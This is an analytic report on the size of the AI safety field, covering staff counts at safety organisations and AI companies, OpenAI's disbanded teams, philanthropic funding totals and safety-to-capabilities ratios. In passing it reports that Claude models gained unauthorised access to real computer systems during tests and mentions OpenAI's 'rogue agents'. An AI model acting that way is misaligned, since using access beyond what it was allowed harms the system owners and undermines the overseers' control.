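These figures differ largely because they use different definitions of whose work counts. McAleese counts work to reduce existential risk. The argument for this definition is that the number is supposed to measure effort on one problem. An engineer who makes a loan-approval system fairer does worthwhile work, but including her would make it harder to tell how many people are trying to prevent a catastrophe.

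A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that McAleese had really counted the people at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on technical safety, some of them nearly full time, but don't use the label or belong to such an organisation. The researcher thought that the count also left out several Chinese institutes and perhaps university programmes in "responsible AI". McAleese's figure of 10 for the centre was also too low, and 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff would have been closer. Using 18 removes more than half of the centre's apparent decline since 2022. The researcher accepted that some employees of safety organisations do not work on safety, but expected the people left out of the count to outnumber them.

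McAleese agreed, giving the example of someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods. His count doesn't include her, even as a fraction. He found organisations by web search and with an AI research tool, which probably made this worse because it favours groups that describe themselves in the words he searched for. Another reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed to a "gigantic literature" in social science on policies for preventing existential risk from AI.

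The label can also bring in people a strict definition would exclude. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes AI safety as preventing human extinction first and the loss of freedom second. Yet the search for the MATS census found the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of psychosis linked to AI, and a four-person initiative that offers Buddhist insights for AI development. Hardly anyone at the companies would count under the strictest definition. One commenter on Finke's analysis wrote that no AI company does any safety work that could stop its systems from killing everyone.

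A related worry is that safety research may only follow progress in capabilities. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues combined standard capability tests into a single score for each of dozens of language models, then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed that score. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models did better. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

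A researcher who spends the year raising such a benchmark score counts as one FTE if her employer is on McAleese's list, and her papers count as safety research. Yet the next, larger model might have brought most of the same improvement without her work. Alignment training, with 457 of the conference papers, is probably the area most open to this criticism, because a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. But a correlation with capability does not make the research worthless, since a model that gives fewer false answers may be safer whatever the cause. The paper also gives no percentage by which to reduce a count of people, because it studied benchmarks.

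The critics of McAleese's list and the critics of safetywashing can both be right. Probably well over 1,100 people do work that is relevant to the safety of advanced AI, and a smaller number do work that would make a catastrophe less likely. No published count measures the second group. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how well each figure indicates the number of people working on catastrophic risk from AI, or the amount of research about it.

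| Method | Figure | Date | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI safety organisations (McAleese) | About 1,100 FTEs | September 2025 | Too low; misses academics and part-time work |
| All English-language AI articles (ETO) | 45,000 articles, about 2% of AI research | 2018–2023 | Too high for those years, because the definition is broad; out of date for 2026 |
| Papers at three conferences | 4.2% over the whole period, 8.3% in 2026 | 2019–2026 | Unclear; includes marginal topics, misses preprints and blog posts |
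| Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" | Over 300 people | 2025 | Too low for policy staff; growth probably too high because of relabelling |
| Expert guess (80,000 Hours) | A few thousand people | Early 2026 | Unclear; no published list |
| Graduates of research fellowships | 2,000 to 2,500 people | Forecast for 2026 | Too high as a count of new researchers |
| Demand for AI safety roles (LinkedIn) | Up 91% in a year | October 2026 | Probably too high as a measure of the field's growth; gives no size |

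## How many people work on safety inside the AI companies?

Most published counts of safety staff inside AI companies come from outsiders, and they differ widely. For OpenAI, one count is 15 people and another is about 200. The companies also move staff between teams and rename or close teams, so a count can go out of date within months.

### Outside counts for seven companies

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese guessed that in September 2025 Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These 90 people made up 15% of the 604 he counted in technical AI safety. He listed another 10 people at OpenAI and 10 at Google DeepMind under governance. The low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprised one reader, and McAleese conceded that he could be underestimating both companies because they had grown rapidly. Meta's figure is small partly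 because the safety group he listed there dates only from 2025.

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much larger count, which she calls a rough estimate (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mint's 2026 figure of 119 for Anthropic may come from the same count. If it does, that leaves about 50 for Google DeepMind, which is consistent with what a reader told McAleese, that its safety team had more than 40 people.

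Growth alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 200 at OpenAI in six months. Olson writes about models that make errors and harm their users' mental health, so her count probably includes people who make ChatGPT safer for its current users. McAleese was looking for research that bears on existential risk, so his count would exclude an engineer who stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, while Olson's might include one. Mentat fairly objects that the total has no clear definition. The number of alignment researchers at OpenAI is probably between the two figures.

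*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by a MATS contractor who surveyed the field in spring 2026, says that xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams". This was one outsider's observation, which MATS did not endorse. Olson's count of two or three people at xAI supports the claim about that company, but she was also counting from outside and could have missed the same staff. The claim about DeepSeek rests on the contractor's impression alone. An outsider could mistake a company that publishes little about its safety work for one that does none.

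The contractor estimated that Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, had 50 employees. That is only an upper limit on the number of safety researchers there, because outsiders cannot tell how many of the employees do safety research.

Total staff numbers are easier to find for companies that have sold shares or plan to. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its share prospectus, which thezvi cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In March, OpenAI planned to expand to 8,000 employees by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a polemical blog post. If OpenAI reached that size and still had 200 safety staff, they would make up 2.5% of the company.

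| Company | Technical safety staff, September 2025 (McAleese) | Later or alternative figure | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 in 2026 (Mint); too low, according to Anthropic | About 5,300, September 2026 (thezvi) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | About 50 in March 2026, if Mint's figure belongs to Olson's count | — |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 in March 2026 (Olson, via Mentat) | 8,000 planned for the end of 2026 (Intelligibberish) |
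| Meta | 5 | — | — |
| xAI | No entry | Two or three in March 2026 (Olson, via Mentat) | — |
| DeepSeek | No entry | Almost none in spring 2026 (*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*) | — |
| Safe Superintelligence | No entry | Between 0 and 50 in spring 2026 | About 50, spring 2026 (*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*) |

### Anthropic's safety teams and transfers

According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic almost certainly has more safety staff now than in 2021, but as a smaller share of its workforce.

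The number of people working on safety depends on which teams are counted. Anthropic sorts its safety goals into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and says that many of them need people from many departments. Even the Alignment team does some work that a strict definition would exclude. Anthropic's *Alignment* page says the team tests models for dishonest or harmful behaviour and also designs the persona of Claude, the company's AI assistant. A pleasant and consistent persona makes Claude a better product and may also make it safer. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a separate group that studies what AI systems can do in areas such as hacking and national security. This is safety research, but most of it is not alignment research.

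Recruitment adds to the uncertainty. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse of its models for such things as nuclear weapons, explosives and financial fraud. Anthropic may not have hired all 32. Epoch AI, a research group that has studied the companies' job advertisements, notes that a single listing can lead to one hire, ten hires or none.

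On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a larger transfer of staff in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post about incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company said it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the move was temporary and that the engineers also worked on reliability and privacy. It describes the move as part of an earlier company-wide push, so the transfer predated the post.

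This was not alignment research, because none of the work requires changing a model's goals. Security engineers keep intruders away from the company's models and data, reliability engineers keep its services running, and privacy engineers limit who can see users' information. Security does affect catastrophic risk, because a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, so some of the 150 arguably count under AI safety in the wide sense. But adding all of them to Mint's 119 would more than double Anthropic's apparent safety staff, even though a three-month transfer would amount to only 37.5 FTEs for the year.

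A second set of transfers did include alignment. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Most came from the teams that train and run its models, so at least some of them left capabilities research. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. They make up about 2% of the workforce and could nearly double the 119, but the effect on alignment research depends on how Anthropic divides them among the four areas.

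### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind. OpenAI said such systems could pose an existential risk and that it had no way to control them. It also promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Compute is computing power, chiefly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

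OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, which is less than "20% of OpenAI's compute" suggests. Split evenly over four years, that would have been 5% of the secured amount each year. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, the same yearly allocation would be 2.5% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after three. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get equal yearly portions or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

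The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, describes this as folding the team into OpenAI's broader research. McAleese put the whole company's technical safety staff at 15 in 2025, fewer than the number left on this team when it was disbanded. Some of the 25 had probably left or changed subjects by then, but others may have continued similar work in teams that he did not recognise as safety teams.

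Leike said publicly that he left because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time, until they reached a "breaking point", as quoted in BTW Media's *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed for its research.

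About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chip time between the quarterly budget rounds. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the attempt failed. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team published one notable study, in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the team lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

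These sources were anonymous, and people who lose a budget dispute may describe it unfairly. But Leike said much the same under his own name, and the sources took some risk in talking, since former staff who criticised OpenAI could lose their shares under its exit agreements. The 20% figure is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it first appears, because ten months into a four-year plan, equal instalments would have delivered only about 4%, and a plan that left most of the compute to the final year would have delivered less. The rejected requests are stronger evidence, because they show that the team wanted compute at the time and the company chose to use it elsewhere.

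OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They favoured rigorous tests of models under development over theoretical work on how to make future models safe. OpenAI later said it was still upholding the 20% commitment and had meant the compute for safety work across the company. This explanation fits poorly with the announcement, which introduced the new team and promised the compute to "this effort" in the same sentence. It also makes the promise harder to check, because almost any compute used to test a model could count as safety work.

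More researchers left over the following months. Fortune (2024) named eight, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. His move to Anthropic lowered OpenAI's safety headcount and raised Anthropic's without changing the size of the field.

### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

After Superalignment, OpenAI closed two more groups, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a single AI system as capable as a person. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news of the Mission Alignment closure in February 2026. It reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

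The closure may not have ended any alignment research. Ropek quotes OpenAI as saying the team's purpose was to make its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Ftrain preserves another version of TechCrunch's opening, in which the team's purpose was to communicate the company's mission to the public and to employees. Platformer also says OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote that mission. A count based on team names could have listed seven people as working on alignment when they mostly did something else.

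In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that in both accounts senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for separate risks. The accounts differ on whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team.

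Nobody appears to have lost a job, so OpenAI's safety headcount could have stayed the same. Adnkronos reported that Dylan Scandinaro, the former head of Preparedness, would concentrate on AI that improves itself. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all of a model's risks together. That could matter if a model seems acceptable to the cyber specialists and to the biologists but is dangerous when someone combines its abilities. OpenAI could answer that combining the assessments is Jain's job. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that three senior people had also left shortly before: Achiam, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke. Their departures barely change a headcount of 200, but losing leaders may change what the remaining staff do.

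### Why can't outsiders check the numbers?

Team pages and LinkedIn profiles seldom show how people divide their time. An engineer on a training team may spend half her time making a model more honest, and someone on a safety team may spend half his time on an ordinary product filter. Only the company can see their assignments, and it has no general duty to publish a safety headcount. Anthropic's total headcount became public because the company was selling shares, but a prospectus can include the number of employees without the number who work on alignment.

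Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of work done. By August 2026, AI agents directed by Anthropic employees worked about six hours for every hour of human work, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports from the same study that the ratio in Anthropic's research departments was 19 to one. Forty safety researchers with many agents may get through more experiments than 100 could a few years ago, but capabilities researchers have the same help, so this doesn't necessarily mean that safety work is catching up. Wilmers and colleagues also find that human attention now limits how much of the agents' output employees can use, so headcounts still matter.

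That study, which used internal employment records, shows that a company can publish detailed figures about its own workforce. It found that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff in a year. With 5,300 employees, 56% would be nearly 3,000 people. Mint's 119 safety staff would be about 4% of that group but only 2% of the whole company, so a safety figure should come with the total it is compared to.

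A company could publish the number of its safety staff, in full-time equivalents, on a fixed date each year, with separate figures for alignment, interpretability, evaluation, misuse prevention, security and policy. It would need to explain how it counts people who divide their time, and list temporary transfers separately so that 150 borrowed engineers are not mistaken for 150 new researchers. After a reorganisation, it could recalculate the previous year's figures under the new structure. It could also publish how much compute each kind of safety work used, which would have settled most of the argument over Superalignment. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's classification unless somebody independent could check it. According to Mathur, Amodei has called for evaluators with access like that of employees. These evaluators could compare the published figures with staff assignments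 and records of chip use.

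## How much money pays for AI safety work?

According to a public digest of their figures, philanthropic funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2025 sum comes to about $500,000 for each of the 1,100 full-time workers in McAleese's count, although governments and AI companies pay some of those people. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on safety.

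### From $9 million to $1.8 billion

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated total spending on AI safety at about $9 million. Many of the field's early funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

McAleese (2023), in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, collected these estimates and added up grants from the main funders' own databases. He found a total of about $80 million for 2023. About $46 million came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals, contributed $4 million. As in his headcounts, McAleese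 included only work on risks from advanced AI.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that summer, gives a best guess for each large funder. The 1 November edition, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), revises many of these guesses. Manifund is a website where people post projects and donors choose which to fund. The table shows the main rows.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026, expected in summer | 2026, expected in November |
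|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker, mostly for one couple | $400M | $1,000M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $350M | $200M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that controls OpenAI | $0 | $250M | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund in Britain and Sweden | no entry | no entry | $100M |
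| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, a second donor | $35M | $30M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors | $0 | $20M | $45M |
| Smaller funders | | $29M | $30M | $93M |
| Total | | $554M | $1,780M | $1,852M |

The November edition also raises the 2025 total slightly, to $566 million.

Funding appears to have risen sevenfold in two years, from $80 million to $554 million, but some of that rise comes from counting more kinds of work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, across technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports only $46 million and $157 million for technical AI safety in those years. Coefficient's giving therefore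 doubled or tripled in 2025, depending on the definition. The bulletin's $400 million is higher than either 2025 figure because it adds up two whole funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general.

### How reliable are the totals?

The two totals for 2026 are close only because large corrections offset each other. Between the editions, Manifund cut its figure for Longview by $150 million and added about $220 million elsewhere, nearly half of it for Astralis, which the first edition had missed.

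The original $350 million figure for Longview came from a running total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The compiler doubled the $177 million increase to get a figure for the whole year. This assumes the second half would match the first, though a few large gifts can make up much of one half's total and not recur. It also assumes the website was up to date in December. Longview said it had directed over $60 million in 2025, which would leave less than $29 million of the $89 million for the previous seven years. If the website was behind, some of the apparent growth in 2026 was money from earlier years. The later figure of $200 million is a target from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down.

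Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund spent most of its last $2.8 million for existing applicants through Lightcone Commons. Manifund says such overlaps shouldn't change the overall picture much. Even if Coefficient had supplied all of BlueDot's grants, the traceable overlaps it describes for 2026 would come to less than $20 million, or about 1% of the total.

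A larger problem is that some rows include money for other causes. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare and democracy. About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, says it covers defence against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Zaremba gives no amount for model safety, the part closest to alignment.

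Unpublished grants cause an error in the opposite direction. Manifund's grant database, Trace, tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007, but Manifund guesses at the missing data for funders that don't report, and AI assigns most of the subject labels. Manifund estimates $47 million for one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but Trace itemises only 9% of that.

### Did funders meet their plans for 2026?

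More than half of the expected total depends on Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, and Coefficient described that figure differently over the year. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because staff might spend their time starting organisations that could use more money later. In a spring recruitment notice, Coefficient Giving (2026) forecast around $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. Muehlhauser (2026), who leads Coefficient's work on AI governance, expected about the same amount for AI alone in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, plus more from other donors. The bulletin used his estimate.

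By September, Coefficient said it was "on track" to commit over $1 billion to AI work, and it listed more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. It had committed $352 million to AI in August alone. This supports Muehlhauser's reading, but the published grants don't yet confirm the total. As of 1 November, published grants from the two funds the bulletin counts totalled $287 million for 2026. Three large AI grants that Coefficient had announced were missing from its database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation; more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into the field. Adding them brings the public total to about $527 million.

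The AI forecast is also hard to fit into Coefficient's budget for all causes. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of that, $1 billion, was for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If both reports are right, at most $850 million would be left for AI after global health and biosecurity, and Coefficient also pays for work on farm animals and economic growth. Perhaps the $2 billion was a cautious round number, or the health money will be paid out over more than one year. Otherwise, Coefficient will give less to AI than forecast.

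Even if Coefficient commits the full $1 billion, grantees won't spend it all in 2026. Redwood's grant covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three. Counting each grant in the year it was decided overstates what grantees have to spend in a year of large awards and understates it in the following years.

Other funders' results are mixed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round, double the summer estimate for the whole year. BlueDot had given $9 million by November, against an expected $4 million. The OpenAI Foundation pledged in March to grant $1 billion over the next year (Fortune, 2026), but that covers all its programmes. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million for AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list of those grants. Visible grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, BlueDot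 and Manifund total about $600 million, a third of the $1.85 billion expected for the year, with two months left.

### Governments and companies

The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million backed partly by charities and companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. A newer programme, AI Forge, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA, the American defence research agency, runs it with the National Science Foundation.

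These sums can't be added up to give an annual budget, because they cover different periods and some of the money comes from donors already in the table. Ordinary research grants are even harder to classify. In 2022, Britain's public research funder set aside £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of several themes. McAleese estimated that universities contributed between $220,000 and $64 million to AI safety in 2023, excluding the National Science Foundation programme. The lower figure counts only academics with ties to effective altruism, while the upper one includes others.

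No developer publishes a safety budget, so how much companies spend on safety is unknown. Such a budget would be hard to draw up because safety and product work overlap. Compute is harder to divide than salaries, since a single run may test both a model's abilities and its safety.

McAleese got around this in 2023 by estimating the cost of running the companies' safety teams as charities. He multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, the total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought the estimate was probably low because large companies use much more computing power than charities.

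The same method gives very different answers with newer headcounts. McAleese uses a figure of $600,000 per person for OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, the 90 technical staff in his 2025 count would cost $54 million a year, and the 373 people in Olson's count would cost $224 million. Pay has also risen, and Berger writes that some safety staff at large AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At $2 million each, Olson's 373 would cost about $750 million a year, more than all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. These figures leave out most of the cost of computing power.

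Companies also pay for some outside research. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year at Nvidia's own valuation, but researchers can't pay salaries with computing power.

### Is the ratio really 1 to 400?

People often compare safety funding with investment in AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 400 times the $1.8 billion in safety funding.

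The comparison is misleading because capital spending buys chips and buildings, while most safety money pays people. A data centre bought in 2026 will run for years, so counting its whole cost in one year exaggerates the gap. If the equipment lasts five years on average, one year's share is $145 billion and the ratio falls to about 1 to 80. The same buildings also serve email, advertising and other companies' websites. Safety teams inside Google and Meta use some of the chips, so part of the capital spending supports safety work.

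Comparing staff costs on both sides would be fairer. At $600,000 each, the roughly 11,000 employees of the four companies in Olson's count would cost $6.6 billion a year, nearly four times the expected safety funding for 2026. At $2 million each, they would cost $22 billion, about twelve times that funding. This comparison is rough because the 11,000 include sales staff and lawyers, and safety grants pay for office space and computing as well as salaries.

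Hardware accounts for most of the difference between the 1-to-400 and 1-to-12 ratios. The hardware gap matters too, because many alignment experiments need large models. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets. A better comparison would be possible if companies published figures on their safety staff and computing. These ratios don't show whether the field could make good use of much more money.

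### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in the table for 2025 and was due to supply 54% in 2026. Most of its funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, also gives through channels that look independent of Coefficient. He provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026, and Tallinn provided the other $34 million. The fund gave about $34 million in all of 2025, so Moskovitz's money accounts for nearly all of its growth.

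The field has already lost one major donor. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of the fund's later grants had to return the money.

A dominant funder can also shape a field without a crisis, because researchers learn which proposals get funded. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant after seeing public statements by the recipient that it found objectionable. Donors are entitled to do this, but researchers with only two or three possible funders have more reason to watch what they say than those with twenty.

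Grantees have tried to rely less on any single funder. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured over $30 million from several funders in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Three of them, Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are on Manifund's list, so FAR.AI's funding is less varied than it looks. Muehlhauser says that some organisations Coefficient admires still have funding gaps because they want money from other funders, which is scarcer. New donors have appeared, including the German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50 million over three to seven years. But in the summer the bulletin's compiler found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

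The next large source of funding may be shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, and 5% of that would match the total expected for AI safety in 2026. TNW objects that the budget for checking AI companies would then shrink if those companies' valuations fell.

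A crash would also leave developers with less to spend on new models, so the need for scrutiny might fall too. The conflict of interest is more worrying. Zaremba says the field needs independent institutions to evaluate model safety, but the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. An institution that took the Foundation's money to test OpenAI's models would depend on OpenAI's owner, even if nobody asked it to soften a finding.

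Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the personal stakes that people at the AI companies have. He also argued that philanthropy must fund this work for now, because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. The record so far supports him. Coefficient gave Redwood a $36 million grant before Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's rogue agents, and most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook shares. His answer will be weaker if Anthropic's shareholders become major donors, as Smith expects.

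Some funders have adopted rules against such conflicts. When Coefficient invests in for-profit AI companies, it and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, now donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that neither gains from the policies they support. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Such a rule protects a funder's independence but means turning away what may soon be the field's largest source of money.

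## Is the field too small?

The usual argument that AI safety has too few people compares it with the rest of AI research. The best-known example is *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team. The essay compared about 300 alignment researchers with "plausibly" 100,000 people working on machine-learning capabilities, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. The 300 came from McAleese's 2022 count. Aschenbrenner guessed the 100,000 from the 30,000 people who attended one machine-learning conference in 2021, so it included everyone in machine learning, even people who have no part in building frontier models.

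Aschenbrenner argued that current alignment methods depend on people judging what a model does, so they stop working once a model produces plans too complicated for anyone to check. He thought researchers could solve this problem through experiments on real models. Progress had been slow, but he did not see that as evidence against his view, because the same amount of effort would not have built GPT-4 either. He wanted a project on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed covid vaccines.

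Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on the problem being solvable. A commenter on the essay doubted that it is, because people, companies and countries want conflicting things and no system could be aligned with all of them. Another replied that aligning a system with almost any ordinary person would be enough to avoid the worst outcomes. Aschenbrenner's goal was even more modest, to get AI systems to do what their operators tell them, so the objection mostly misses his argument. The first commenter also worried that if alignment looks just promising enough, companies may build dangerous systems sooner in the hope that somebody will solve it in time, which is harder to answer.

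### What is the ratio now?

The ratio varies widely depending on who counts as an AI researcher. The table divides recent figures by McAleese's 604 technical FTEs in all but the first and last rows.

| Comparison group | Size | People per safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's guess for machine learning, 2023 | 100,000 | About 330, using 300 safety researchers |
| AI researchers in a UN-backed study of 2015–2024 | Nearly 200,000 | About 330 |
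| US workers who develop AI systems, March 2026 | 519,000 | About 860 |
| Technical AI professionals worldwide, without China's domestic workforce | Over 1.6 million | Over 2,600 |
| All staff of four frontier developers, March 2026 | Over 11,000 | About 30, using Olson's 373 safety staff |

The second row comes from a study by a United Nations agency and the Chinese firm Dongbi Data, which Peng reports on in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*. It matches Aschenbrenner's ratio only by coincidence, since the two figures come from different methods. Even counts of published researchers differ. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Dongbi Data study found 52,000 AI researchers in China. *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that a different analysis in the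 same month found 30,000.

The 519,000 figure comes from CSET, the think tank behind the Emerging Technology Observatory, and includes people who adapt and install AI systems as well as those who design them. The 1.6 million figure comes from interface, a European think tank whose study *Talent in, talent out* examines where technical AI workers move. Most people in either group don't work on frontier models.

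The last row is the most relevant to warnings about extinction, because those companies build the systems the warnings are about. Aschenbrenner made a similar comparison in 2023, when about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, or about 1 in 57, were on its scalable alignment team. He did not blame the company, which he said would gladly have hired more alignment researchers if it could find good ones. Olson's higher figure of about 1 in 30 is not directly comparable, because she counted many kinds of safety work rather than a single team.

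These ratios don't show how many safety researchers the world needs. A small group can serve the whole industry if one alignment method works on every model. But if each generation of models fails in new ways, the work grows with the industry, and a falling ratio is a bad sign.

### Is safety growing more slowly than capabilities?

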